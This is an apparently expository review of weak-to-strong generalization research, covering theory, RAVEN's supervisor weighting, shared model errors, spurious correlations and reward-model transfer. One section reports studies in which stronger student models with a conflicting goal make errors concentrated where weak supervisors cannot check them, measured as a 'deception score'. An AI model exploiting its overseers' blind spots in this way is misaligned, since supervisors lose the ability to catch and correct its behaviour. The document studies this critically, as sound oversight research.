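Two papers from 2026 address what the student must already have learnt. Yao and colleagues tested Pythia and OLMo and found that only students from later in pretraining beat their supervisors. To explain this, they model pretraining as finding the main direction of variation in the data, and fine-tuning as moving from there towards the direction that matters for the task. In this model, the student succeeds only if the main direction is clear in the pretraining data and close to the task direction, the supervisor's systematic bias stays below a limit, and training takes small enough steps.

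If these conditions hold, the student's error falls and then levels off. Part of the remaining error is proportional to the square of the supervisor's bias, so doubling the bias quadruples that part. If the student learned nothing relevant in pretraining, the theory predicts that it will fail even with correct labels. The proof covers only starting points within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the target, depending on the network, but in simulations students succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees away, so readers shouldn't take the exact thresholds too seriously.

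The language-model results do roughly fit the theory. Performance improved after about the first 15 of 154 Pythia checkpoints, then fluctuated around a plateau. The accuracy of a linear probe for the relevant concept at a given checkpoint predicted the student's eventual accuracy better than the checkpoint's pretraining loss did. For Pythia on a harmlessness dataset, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in student accuracy. This is a correlation, but it suggests that probes and weak labels both depend largely on how accessible the concept is in the model's representations.

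In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) simulate a student whose pretraining has narrowed the location of the relevant feature to 128 of the 1,024 input dimensions. After training on the weak supervisor's outputs, many of the student's neurons aligned closely with the feature (about 0.95, where 1 is perfect), while the neurons for another task kept their own feature. Ordinary fine-tuning instead pulled those neurons towards the new feature.

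This is a weaker result than the usual meaning of weak-to-strong generalisation. The student's guaranteed accuracy on the target feature is limited by both the supervisor's error and the share of training data that belongs to other tasks. The student surpasses its supervisor by learning the feature while keeping other abilities that the supervisor never had. The theory predicts trouble when the supervisor is inaccurate, when the student has no information about where to find the feature, or when the other tasks occupy too few neurons for the student to retain them through training. It also covers only a two-layer network and leaves out how the final layer combines the features into a score.

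None of these theories implies that a wider gap helps by itself. A stronger student may have better features, but it may also be able to represent more of its supervisor's mistakes. A weaker supervisor raises the number of labels needed in Wu and Sahai's setting. In Yao's setting, it raises the remaining error if the extra weakness is systematic.

### Errors where the supervisor is ignorant

Average accuracy also doesn't show where a student's mistakes fall, which matters because a supervisor can catch only the mistakes it recognises. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Super(ficial)-alignment* for students with a second goal that conflicted with the supervisor's. They used 12,000 examples in which one of two responses was more harmless. They used a third of the examples to train the weak and strong models on correct labels, a third received weak labels, and the rest formed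 the test set. The models ranged from GPT-2 to Mistral 7B, with further tests on Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

The team trained each student in three ways:

1. Without conflict, it learnt only from the supervisor's labels on harmlessness.
2. With explicit conflict, the training loss also pushed it further towards the harmful response whenever it already preferred that response.
3. With implicit conflict, it also trained on 4,000 correctly labelled examples about helpfulness.

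They then took the test cases that a student got right without the conflict but wrong with it. Their "deception score" is the share of these new errors for which the strong model knows the answer and the weak model doesn't. A model counts as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gives the right answer a confidence of at least 0.75. If the conflict causes 100 new errors and 30 of them meet this condition, the score is 0.30.

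When the students were reward models, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2. Scores rose with the student's capability and fell with the supervisor's. The same pattern appeared when the team trained models directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and when they moved the confidence cut-off to 0.70, 0.80 or 0.85. In these experiments, students behaved worse where their supervisors lacked knowledge, and this effect grew as the capability gap widened.

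Errors scattered at random would also give a positive score, so a positive score does not establish deception, although Yang and colleagues take any positive score as evidence of it. If the blind spot contains 30% of the test cases, random scattering would give a score of about 0.30. The blind spot also grows as the student improves, which raises the score without any change in behaviour. The team checked this with the largest GPT-2 as supervisor and found that the score rose faster than the size of the blind spot, especially under explicit conflict. This is better evidence that errors concentrate in the blind spot, though each experiment was run only once.

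Bad labels may also explain some of the concentration. The supervisor's labels are least reliable where it is ignorant, so the student probably makes more mistakes there during training, and the explicit conflict acts precisely where the student is already mistaken. Under implicit conflict, the team kept only the correct and confident labels, and the scores did not improve. This counts against bad labels as the whole explanation. But the filter also removes examples from the supervisor's blind spot, so the student may have had little there to counter the competing goal. The score measures where errors fall, but doesn't show whether the student is exploiting its supervisor's ignorance or has simply had poor guidance.

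The team acknowledges that the results without conflict have the same ambiguity. Stronger students again made more errors in the blind spot relative to models trained on correct labels, but this could just reflect where the weak labels were wrong. When the team trained models directly on preferences, students of the two smallest GPT-2 models did not match their supervisors, so some of the scores come from students that had failed to generalise.

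Bootstrapping through an intermediate model lowered the scores for Mistral 7B but did not eliminate the problem. Another possible safeguard is to look for students whose predictions are unstable. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) counts cases where the strong model is confidently wrong while the weak one is uncertain. Of the quantities it examines, variance in the strong model is most strongly associated with these cases. Variance is an attractive warning sign because researchers can estimate it without correct labels. However, it would miss a mistake that every version of the student makes, and a bias shared with the supervisor could cause such a mistake.

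### Which properties pass from supervisor to student

A supervisor may have qualities besides accuracy that are worth passing on. *Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a 14-million-parameter Pythia model to supervise a 410-million-parameter one, and tested four properties. Fairness meant predicting high incomes at similar rates for men and women in census data. Robustness to unfamiliar text meant judging the sentiment of sentences rewritten in other styles, such as Shakespearean English. Adversarial robustness meant staying accurate on inputs altered to cause mistakes, and privacy meant not reproducing text from the emails used in training.

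They compared ordinary training with training that also encouraged a given property, either in the supervisor alone or in both the supervisor and the student. A property passed if the student did better on it than the supervisor and the strong ceiling did better than the student.

| Extra training for the property | Fairness | Unfamiliar text | Adversarial inputs | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
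| Neither model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervisor only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Robustness to unfamiliar text was the most dependable property. When only the supervisor had the extra training, it scored 72% on the rewritten sentences and its student scored 75%. This is encouraging for use on new data, but the measure is accuracy, so a larger model that is better at sentiment in general would also score higher, even if it were no more robust. Comparing how far each model's accuracy drops between ordinary and rewritten sentences would isolate robustness better.

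Some improvement can carry over even where the table has a "no". Extra training raised the supervisor's adversarial accuracy from 71% to 78%. The student also became more robust, but it did not overtake the improved supervisor. Fairness followed a similar pattern.

Privacy did not transfer. When only the supervisor was given extra privacy training, the share of private text an attacker could extract fell from 18% to 14% for the supervisor, but only from 45% to 44% for the student. Training the student for privacy as well lowered its rate to 26%, still well above the supervisor's. Larger models memorise more, and the student had trained on a separate set of emails that the supervisor's protections did not cover. The strong ceiling was no more private than the supervisor, so privacy could not have met the study's criterion for transfer. It seems that a student can learn a property that shows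 in the labels, such as even treatment of two groups, but that a property of how a model handled its own training data has to be trained into the student separately.

### How far the results extend to wider gaps

Pawelczyk and colleagues repeated the tests with a 70-million-parameter supervisor and a 1-billion-parameter student. The results for fairness and unfamiliar text generally held across all four pairings. With the larger supervisor, adversarial robustness no longer passed to either student when both models had the extra training. Since a fivefold change in supervisor size reversed a result among such small models, it is risky to assume that the result will hold for models thousands of times larger.

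The size of the gap may be the wrong thing to extrapolate from. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which tests a method for learning from a weak model's preferences, reports that a 7-billion-parameter student improved more under a supervisor of its own size than under one with 1.5 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter student with a 3-billion-parameter supervisor also improved more than a 3-billion-parameter student with a 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor, although the size ratios are similar. The supervisor's weakness and the student's strength seem to have separate effects, which a single number for the gap can't distinguish. OpenAI's curves for language and chess also ran in opposite directions.

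Specific PGR values, and even the direction of a trend, are therefore weak evidence about much wider gaps. It is safer to expect systematic errors to persist, because this follows from several of the theories and also appears in experiments. It is also safer to expect the blind spot to grow. Suppose a supervisor knows the answers to 60% of cases, and the student knows all of those too. If the student knows 70%, the blind spot is 10% of all cases, and if the student knows 95%, it is 35%. The supervisor then can't check a growing share of the student's behaviour, whether or not the student behaves any worse there.

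Researchers could test extrapolation by fitting a trend to narrow gaps and predicting the result for a much wider one before running the experiment. They would need to predict the errors in the blind spot as well as the average accuracy. Suppose a weaker student makes 200 errors on 1,000 cases, a fifth of them in the blind spot, and a stronger student makes 150, half of them in the blind spot. Accuracy would rise from 80% to 85%, but the number of errors the supervisor can't recognise would rise from 40 to 75.

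## When the weak supervisor labels unfamiliar data

In most of the experiments so far, the weak supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had learnt from. Jeon and colleagues instead gave it unfamiliar data to label. The strong ceiling comes from training the strong model on correct labels for the same data, so it would also fall if that data were harder. A low performance gap recovered (PGR) therefore mostly reflects the quality of the supervisor's labels.

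### From clean photographs to corrupted ones

The first test used ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand categories, and ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption to them, including blur, fog and random noise. AlexNet learnt from clean photographs, then labelled other photographs to train a student built on DINO ResNet-50, a newer image model. The PGR was 0.74 when AlexNet labelled clean photographs. It fell to 0.44 for altered colour saturation and 0.20 for elastic distortion, and was below 0.10 for 16 of the 19 corruptions.

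These figures come from the first of two versions of the experiment, in which the student did worse than AlexNet on 6 corruptions. In the second, the team retrained AlexNet's final layer from different random starting points, and the PGR was negative for 14. Averaging the two gives the paper's headline result, that the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19. (One of the 11, fog, is doubtful, because the second version lists a negative PGR beside a student accuracy slightly above AlexNet's.)

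The student never fell far below its supervisor. In the worst case, a distortion like frosted glass, AlexNet got 9.6% right in the second version and the student got 7.8%. But the ceiling was 31.8%, so the student gained none of the 22 points between AlexNet's score and the ceiling.

AlexNet's labels were sometimes almost useless, with only about 4% correct under one kind of noise. But low accuracy doesn't fully explain the low PGR. AlexNet still labelled 38% of JPEG-compressed photographs correctly, yet the PGR was 0.10 in the first version and slightly negative in the second. A likely reason is that a given corruption repeatedly pushes AlexNet towards the same wrong categories, and students tend to copy such systematic mistakes.

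### How RAVEN weights several supervisors

Supervisors that are equally good on familiar data can differ a lot on unfamiliar data. In one of the team's datasets, pictures from wildlife cameras, the supervisors' accuracies were within about 2 points of each other on familiar locations but had a standard deviation of 6.6 points on new ones. The team's remedy, RAVEN (robust adaptive weighting), therefore uses several supervisors and learns how much to rely on each:

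1. Train several supervisors, usually three, on the same labelled data from different random starting points.
2. Let each of them label the new data, and pick out the "easy" examples, on which they all choose the same answer.
3. Warm up the student on the easy examples alone, with equal weight on every supervisor. This takes 10%, 20% or 50% of training.
4. Continue on all the data. At each step, move the student towards the weighted average of the supervisors' labels, and move the weights towards the supervisors whose labels best fit the student's current predictions.

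Without the warm-up, the weights could settle on whichever supervisor happened to resemble the untrained student.

Both updates in step 4 reduce the same cross-entropy loss. With f for the student's probability of "yes", w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the supervisors' probabilities, and θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ for their weights, which add up to 1,

loss = CE(f, θ₁w₁ + θ₂w₂ + θ₃w₃) = θ₁ · CE(f, w₁) + θ₂ · CE(f, w₂) + θ₃ · CE(f, w₃)

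Suppose the question is whether a picture shows a fox, and the three supervisors give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. With equal weights, the student's target is 0.6. If the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, its cross-entropies with the three supervisors are 0.36, 0.50 and 1.47. RAVEN subtracts a small multiple of each cross-entropy from that supervisor's weight, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With a multiple of 0.1, which is much larger than in the real experiments, the weights become 0.39, 0.37 and 0.24. The third supervisor loses weight because it disagreed with the student, and the target rises to 0.67.

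The calculation would be the same if the animal were a dog. Like OpenAI's confidence loss, RAVEN relies on the student already being right more often than wrong.

In the example, the first supervisor gained more weight even though the second supervisor's 0.8 matched the student exactly. Cross-entropy is lower for a supervisor that is confident in the answer the student favours, so a supervisor could gain weight just by becoming overconfident on unfamiliar data.

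In practice each supervisor has one weight for the whole dataset, so the cross-entropies are averages over many examples. The team also tried giving each supervisor a separate weight for each example, which should help if one supervisor is better on foxes and another on birds. But the PGR on images fell from 0.16 to 0.12, probably because so many weights are hard to learn.

### What the gains are percentages of

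The image tests used wildlife pictures from new camera locations, tissue slides from a new hospital and satellite images from a different period. In the text tests, supervisors labelled Amazon reviews by new reviewers, or American medical exam questions after training on Indian ones. In the preference tests, supervisors that had learnt to pick the more helpful of two responses had to pick the more harmless one, and supervisors trained on summaries had to pick the more human-like chat response.

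| Test | Student | PGR, one supervisor | PGR, best alternative | PGR, RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, average of three datasets | DINO ViT-B/8 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Amazon reviews | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Amazon reviews | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Amazon reviews | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Medical exams | Meditron 7B | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Medical exams | Meditron 70B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
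| Helpful to harmless | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Summaries to human-like chat | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

AlexNet supervised the image student. The supervisor for Llama 3.1 had 1 billion parameters, and the supervisors for the other language models had half a billion. The alternatives included a plain average of the supervisors and two OpenAI methods, confidence loss and bootstrapping.

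Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN's PGR was higher than the best alternative's by 55% for images, 57% for text and 33% for preferences, in relative terms. On images, PGR rose from 0.104 to 0.161 and accuracy rose from 49.7% to about 52%. The ceiling was about 84%, so five-sixths of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling remained. The text and preference figures average the relative increases across tests, including some with tiny gaps. On the medical questions, the smaller Meditron scored 26.3% with the best alternative and 26.5% with RAVEN. This counts as a 40% increase in PGR because only 1.9 points separated the supervisor from the ceiling. All the scores in this medical test are close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

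The result for Qwen2.5 7B on Amazon reviews is much more convincing. RAVEN reached 70.2% accuracy, compared with 67.8% for the best alternative and a ceiling of 70.8%, and its accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points between runs. But in both cases where the team kept the supervisor and used a larger student of the same kind, RAVEN's advantage almost disappeared. A separate test with GPT-2 supervising Qwen2.5 7B gave 0.298 for RAVEN and 0.295 for plain training. These are only a few comparisons, but they are the most similar to the problem RAVEN is meant to solve.

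In the preference tests, GPT-4o compared the student's responses from before and after training. For harmlessness, the trained student's win rate was 61.4% with one supervisor, 64.0% with RAVEN and 67.0% for the ceiling. Plain training lost little from the shift here, with a PGR of 0.22 compared with 0.23 when the supervisors had learnt about harmlessness, though the shifted test had three times as many training examples.

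Much of the benefit on images came from having three supervisors. Averaging their labels with equal weights raised PGR from 0.02 to 0.10. Adding only the warm-up made almost no further difference, adding only learnt weights gave 0.14, and the full method gave 0.16. On the corrupted ImageNet photographs, RAVEN mostly prevented harm without recovering much of the student's ability. It brought PGR above zero for all but two corruptions, but above 0.02 for only six.

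### Why the best supervisor usually gets the most weight

In most runs, RAVEN gave the highest weight to the supervisor that was most accurate on the new data, although it had no correct labels to check the supervisors against. The team's explanation is that after the warm-up, the student roughly imitates the supervisors' average. If that average usually gives the same answer as the best supervisor, the best supervisor will agree with the student most and gain weight. The student then moves closer to that supervisor, which raises the supervisor's weight further.

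The argument assumes most of what it sets out to explain, which is that the group's answers resemble those of its best member. Suppose two supervisors mistake foxes for dogs at night and the third doesn't. The average label for a fox at night is "dog", so a student that imitates the average will agree with the two mistaken supervisors and shift weight away from the third. The student avoids this only if its own features are good enough. For example, it might learn what foxes look like from daytime pictures, on which all three supervisors agree, and recognise them at night before the mistaken labels have much effect.

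The experiments suggest that something like this often works. For comparison, Jeon's team used the correct labels to find the best supervisor and trained the student only on that one. This gave an average PGR of 0.150 on images, slightly below RAVEN's 0.161, so RAVEN did about as well as using the correct labels to pick the best supervisor.

More worryingly, when RAVEN gave the highest weight to the wrong supervisor, the supervisors' accuracies were further apart than usual. For the tissue slides, the standard deviation of their accuracies was 6.9 points in these runs and 3.4 in the others. RAVEN therefore seems more likely to choose the wrong supervisor when the choice matters more.

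No method can guarantee the right weights from unlabelled data. *Accuracy Is Not Value* constructs two situations that share the same inputs, the same labels from two supervisors and the same trained students. The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one situation and the reverse in the other, and only correct labels can distinguish them. The most accurate supervisor may not be the right one to prefer, because a student inherits only the errors its features can express. In another of the paper's examples, supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 lead to a student with an error of either 3 or 6, depending on the kind of error they make. These proofs cover linear students and don't imply that RAVEN will usually fail, but its success on one dataset is weak evidence that it will succeed on the next. Even a modest set of correct labels from the new data would help, because the number needed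 depends more on the number of supervisors than on the size of the student.

### When every supervisor makes the same mistake

Weighting can't correct an error that all the supervisors share. If all three give "fox" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a dog, every weighted average is 0.9. Because the supervisors agree, RAVEN also treats the picture as easy and trains the student on it first.

Shared errors are common among language models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked pairs of models to judge the same claims and measured how often both accepted a false one. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors,

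false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% if their errors were independent. For one type of linear probe, the team found an average error correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them, which would raise the 4% to 9.8% and 8.2% respectively. Choosing models from different families made their errors less alike but hardly changed how often both were wrong. Measured false agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with that probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

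Adding more models may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The problem may also grow with capability, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend. It also found that students gained more from weak supervisors whose mistakes differed from their own.

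A consistency check can catch some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked each model to judge a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they share at least one error. A similar check on RAVEN's easy examples could remove some bad labels before the warm-up. It would miss cases where every supervisor accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, and training models to be consistent makes such cases a larger share of the remaining shared errors.

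A more radical option, used in *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026), is for the supervisor to estimate the student's mistakes instead of giving it answers to copy. The student makes predictions on the original data, which has correct labels. The supervisor learns to predict the student's errors there, then estimates the student's errors on the new data. The student adjusts its predictions accordingly, and the process repeats.

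Suppose the supervisor always underestimates by half, and the right value is 8. A student that copies it will answer 4, however much data it has. If the student instead starts at 0 and repeatedly adds the supervisor's estimate of its remaining error, it moves to 4, then 6, then 7, and approaches 8. Yamamoto and Wainwright prove a similar result for a family of regression methods, where copying can leave a constant error at any sample size but their method achieves the best possible rate. Their method requires the rule connecting inputs to answers to be the same in the old and new data. The student also needs the original labelled examples, which with human supervisors would be the questions people can already check.

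### Whether random seeds can stand in for people

Jeon's team uses supervisors trained from different random seeds as a stand-in for human annotators with different backgrounds, and acknowledges that this may not capture the real variety. Models that differ only in their seeds share training data and an architecture, so much of their disagreement is probably accidental and averages out. Mistakes that people share, such as those from a common textbook, would not average out.

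The team made the supervisors more varied in two further image experiments. When the supervisors had three different architectures, RAVEN's average PGR was 0.10, compared with 0.05 for the best alternative. When they were trained on data from different cameras, hospitals or periods, the averages were 0.10 and 0.08. RAVEN's PGR was lower in both experiments than the 0.16 it reached when the supervisors differed only in random seed, and on the wildlife pictures it was no better than the best alternative in either experiment. The supervisors' accuracies also changed between these set-ups, so the lower PGR doesn't show that variety hurts. A fairer test would use people, such as radiologists from several hospitals labelling scans from a machine none of them has used, with later biopsy results as the answer key.

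### Which labels guided the tuning

For the image tests, the team had to choose RAVEN's settings, including two learning rates and the lengths of the warm-up and training. They set aside 10% of the data from the new distribution and chose the settings with the lowest loss on it. The paper doesn't state whether they calculated that loss with correct labels or the supervisors' own. If they used correct labels, the method had help that it wouldn't have in real use. OpenAI's experiment had the same problem with choosing when to stop training, and EleutherAI avoided it in its replication by using weak labels to decide when to stop.

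The team tuned the alternatives too, so all the methods may have had the same help. RAVEN could still benefit more, because it has more settings to tune. Its search for the image tests covered 192 combinations, whereas plain training with the same choices of learning rate and length would have 16. Repeating the experiments with only the supervisors' labels for tuning would settle the question with little extra work.

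### When the mix of cases changes

Data can be unfamiliar to the supervisor simply because familiar cases appear in different proportions. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study this using a standard example, in which most pictures of cows show pasture and most pictures of camels show desert. A model can do well on such data by using the background. The exceptions, such as cows in the desert, form a minority group on which this shortcut fails.

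Two minority shares matter. Call the share in the supervisor's training data a, and the share in the data it labels for the student b. In the simplest case of the theory, the student has plenty of weak labels and the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways. Their errors on test data with a minority share of t are then proportional to

supervisor: k + s · (t − a)²
student: 1 + s · (b − a)²

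Here s measures how far apart the two groups are in the supervisor's features. The value of k is at least 2 and grows with the number of ways those features mix the group with the task.

Suppose k is 2, s is 20 and the test data is balanced, so t is 0.5. If the supervisor learnt from data with a minority share of 0.4, its error is 2 + 20 × 0.01 = 2.2. If the student's data has the same share, the student's error is 1, a clear gain. If that share is only 0.1, the student's error is 1 + 20 × 0.09 = 2.8, which is worse than the supervisor's. For these three shares, there is no gain whenever s exceeds 12.5 × (k − 1), and adding more weak labels doesn't help.

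The theory predicts a gain whenever the two shares match and there are enough weak labels, even if both datasets are badly unbalanced. Giving the student better-balanced data can therefore increase its error. When a is 0.05, the supervisor's error is 6.05. The student's error is 1 if b is also 0.05, but 5.05 if b is 0.5. The supervisor's labels are most reliable for the mix of cases it learnt from, and balancing the student's data moves it away from that mix.

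Liu and colleagues tested this with ten pairs of models on each of four image datasets, which combined birds with backgrounds, age with gender, objects with backgrounds, and cats and dogs with indoor and outdoor scenes. When the supervisor had been trained on balanced data, a larger minority share in the student's data increased the average gain in 36 of 40 cases. When the supervisor had been trained on the original unbalanced data, raising the minority share in the student's data to a half reduced the average gain in 32 of 40. Each comparison used the same supervisor, so the smaller gains mean that the students were less accurate.

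These results support the theory's predicted direction more strongly than its exact formula. The theory assumes that both models' features can express the right answer and that all errors come from noise and limited data. It therefore doesn't cover a supervisor that stays wrong about the minority no matter how much data it is trained on.

### Retraining on confident examples

When the shares don't match, Liu and colleagues add a second round of training. After the usual weak-to-strong training, they keep the examples on which the student is most confident, for instance the top 40%, and retrain it on the supervisor's labels for those. They also replace cross-entropy with a gentler loss. If p is the probability that the student gives to the supervisor's label,

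loss = (1 − p^q) / q

where q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. With q at 0.7 and p at 0.9, the two losses are almost the same, at about 0.10 and 0.11. When the student strongly disagrees with the label and p is 0.01, cross-entropy is 4.6 but the gentler loss is only 1.4. A few bad labels therefore have much less influence.

The effect of the selection step depends on the mismatch. If the supervisor's data was unbalanced and the student's is balanced, the confident examples come almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all of them have correct labels. Keeping only these lowers the student's minority share towards the supervisor's. Dropping minority examples helps the minority group because those are the examples the supervisor labels worst. In this setting, accuracy on the lowest-scoring group in the bird dataset was on average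 32% higher than with plain weak-to-strong training.

Across datasets and both kinds of mismatch, average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons, with mean relative gains of 4% to 12%. These gains are percentages of accuracy, not PGR, so they can't be compared directly with RAVEN's 55%. A 7% relative gain on 70% accuracy is almost 5 percentage points, which is more than RAVEN gained over the best alternative on images, though the datasets and baselines differ.

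The retraining needs no labels showing which group an example belongs to, but it is less clear whether the tuning can do without group information. The team searched over the share of examples to keep and over q. Where it needed validation data, it used a fifth of the balanced test pool, which had correct labels. It also let the method keep at most 60% of the examples when the supervisor's data was unbalanced and the student's was balanced, but up to all of them in the opposite case. Using the same limits requires knowing which way the mix of groups has changed.

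## When a reward model meets a new preference dataset

In Jeon's experiments, the data was unfamiliar only to the supervisor. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse case, where the supervisor labels the kind of data it learnt from and the student is tested on unfamiliar data after training. RAVEN doesn't address this case, because it guards against bad labels on new data. The supervisor and student are both reward models. They often lost a lot of accuracy on new datasets, but most of the loss also appeared when the strong model had trained on the training dataset's own labels instead of weak ones.

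### Six datasets and two pairs of models

Each example has a prompt and two responses, one marked as better. Three of the datasets concern helpfulness and three concern harmlessness. Average lengths are in tokens.

| Dataset | Where the preferences came from | Prompt | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | Crowdworkers chose the more helpful response | 162 | 56 |
| HelpSteer3 | Several trained annotators judged each pair | 565 | 389 |
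| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 scored each response on four aspects | 182 | 275 |
| Anthropic Harmless | Crowdworkers tried to provoke harm and marked the worse response | 149 | 38 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Judgements of which response is safer | 61 | 82 |
| RAIL | Several criteria for responsible AI | 137 | 47 |

Llama 3.2 1B supervised Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 1.7B supervised Qwen3 8B. The supervisor trained on half of one dataset, the source, and labelled the other half for the student. The team tested both models on new examples from the source. They also tested both, without adaptation, on the two other datasets that cover the same quality, the targets. With six sources and two pairs of models, this gives 12 source tests and 24 target tests.

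The team compared plain training, OpenAI's confidence loss and an earlier method called SEAM. In SEAM, the strong model writes reasons based on general principles, and the weak model then chooses the label.

### Gain on the source, gain on the target and net transfer

The paper uses three measures, all in percentage points of accuracy:

source gain = student on source − supervisor on source
target gain = student on target − supervisor on target
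net transfer = target gain − any loss on the source

If the student did at least as well as its supervisor on the source, net transfer equals the target gain.

The SEAM results show why the team wanted the third measure, net transfer. When the Llama models were trained on HelpSteer3, the supervisor scored 74.03% on that dataset and the SEAM student scored 58.36%, a loss of 15.67 points. On Anthropic Helpful, the supervisor scored 52.96% and the student 62.91%, a gain of 9.95 points. Net transfer is therefore 9.95 − 15.67 = −5.72 points.

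This treats a point lost on the source as equal to a point lost on the target, which won't suit every use. A developer who only needed to judge conversations like those in Anthropic Helpful would still choose SEAM, because no other method did better there.

A student can also have a positive target gain while performing very poorly. The plain student in the same test fell from 75.74% on HelpSteer3 to 54.42% on Anthropic Helpful, where guessing gives 50%. Its target gain was still +1.46 because its supervisor scored even closer to 50%. Plain students beat their supervisors in 22 of the 24 target tests, by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 1.2 points on the source tests. The students' advantage therefore usually carried over, even where both models had become much less accurate.

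### How PGR reached 1537.5%

The paper also reports performance gap recovered (PGR), and some of the values are absurd. For Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF, the supervisor scored 87.97%, the strong ceiling 88.05% and the student trained with the confidence loss 89.20%:

PGR = (89.20 − 87.97) / (88.05 − 87.97) = 1.23 / 0.08 = 15.375, or 1537.5%

The test set has 1,222 pairs, so the 0.08-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is a single pair. If the ceiling had got two fewer pairs right, PGR would have been about −15, even with the student's score unchanged. The supervisor's and ceiling's scores each had a standard deviation of more than 0.4 points between runs, about five times the gap.

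The other extreme is SEAM with Qwen on Anthropic Helpful, where the supervisor scored 71.05%, the ceiling 71.31% and the student 67.63%. Relative to the supervisor, the student was 3.42 points lower and the ceiling only 0.26 points higher, so the paper reports a PGR of −1315.4%. PGR makes this loss look over four times worse than SEAM's 15.67-point loss with Llama on HelpSteer3, where PGR was −295.1% because the ceiling was more than 5 points above the supervisor.

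On four of the six Qwen source tests, the ceiling was less than one point above the supervisor. Le and colleagues keep PGR for comparison with earlier work but warn about small gaps, so the plain difference in accuracy is a much safer measure here.

### ANCHOR keeps the student near its pretrained activations

The team suspects that the pretrained strong model already has broadly useful features for judging responses, and that fine-tuning on one dataset's weak labels makes it rely more on features specific to that dataset. For instance, it might learn to favour a length or layout that the dataset's annotators happened to like.

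Their remedy, representation anchoring (ANCHOR), penalises this movement. The difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses, r₁ − r₂, determines the probability that the first is better:

f = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73. ANCHOR keeps a frozen copy of the strong model from before fine-tuning and adds a second term to the usual cross-entropy with the supervisor's probability, w:

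loss = CE(f, w) + λ · (D₁ + D₂)

D₁ and D₂ measure how far the student's activations have moved on each response. Each is the average squared difference between the student's final-layer activations and the frozen copy's, over every entry of every response token. If a response had one token with two activations, (3, 1) in the student and (1, 1) in the copy, D would be (2² + 0²)/2 = 2. The team set λ, which controls the strength of the penalty, to 0.0001. In a typical run, ANCHOR added about 14% to training time. It adds no time after training, because the frozen copy is no longer needed.

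### Does drift explain the lost accuracy?

The team measured how far the Llama students had moved from the pretrained model after training on HelpSteer3. Most of the movement was in the middle and final layers, and ANCHOR generally reduced it. The student that stayed closest, with λ at 0.01, scored 58.21% on Anthropic Helpful, compared with 61.15% at 0.0001 and 54.42% with no penalty, so some movement evidently helps. Since 0.0001 was the weakest penalty tested, an even weaker one might do better.

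Next, the team froze these students and fitted linear probes to their activations, using HelpSteer3's own labels. The probe on the ANCHOR student beat the one on the plain student by 4.1 points on HelpSteer3, 4.9 on Anthropic Helpful and 0.9 on UltraFeedback, so the ANCHOR student's activations held more accessible information about preferences. But if plain training had mainly replaced general features with ones specific to HelpSteer3, the plain student should have trailed mainly on the new datasets. Overfitting to the supervisor's mistakes would explain why it trailed on all three. A probe on the strong model before any fine-tuning would be a useful control. If that probe transferred better than the plain student's, fine-tuning must have damaged something useful.

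Other ways of limiting fine-tuning also helped the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3:

| Training method | Source gain | Target gain, Anthropic Helpful | Target gain, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Fewer trainable weights | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| Confidence loss | −2.12 | 8.06 | 7.64 |
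| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

This fits the drift explanation, with two complications. The confidence loss nearly matched ANCHOR on both targets without penalising drift, though it lost accuracy on the source. For Qwen, early stopping and training fewer weights both did worse than plain training on all three datasets. Drift is plausibly part of the problem, but the team doesn't claim it is the only cause.

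### What 41 wins out of 60 amount to

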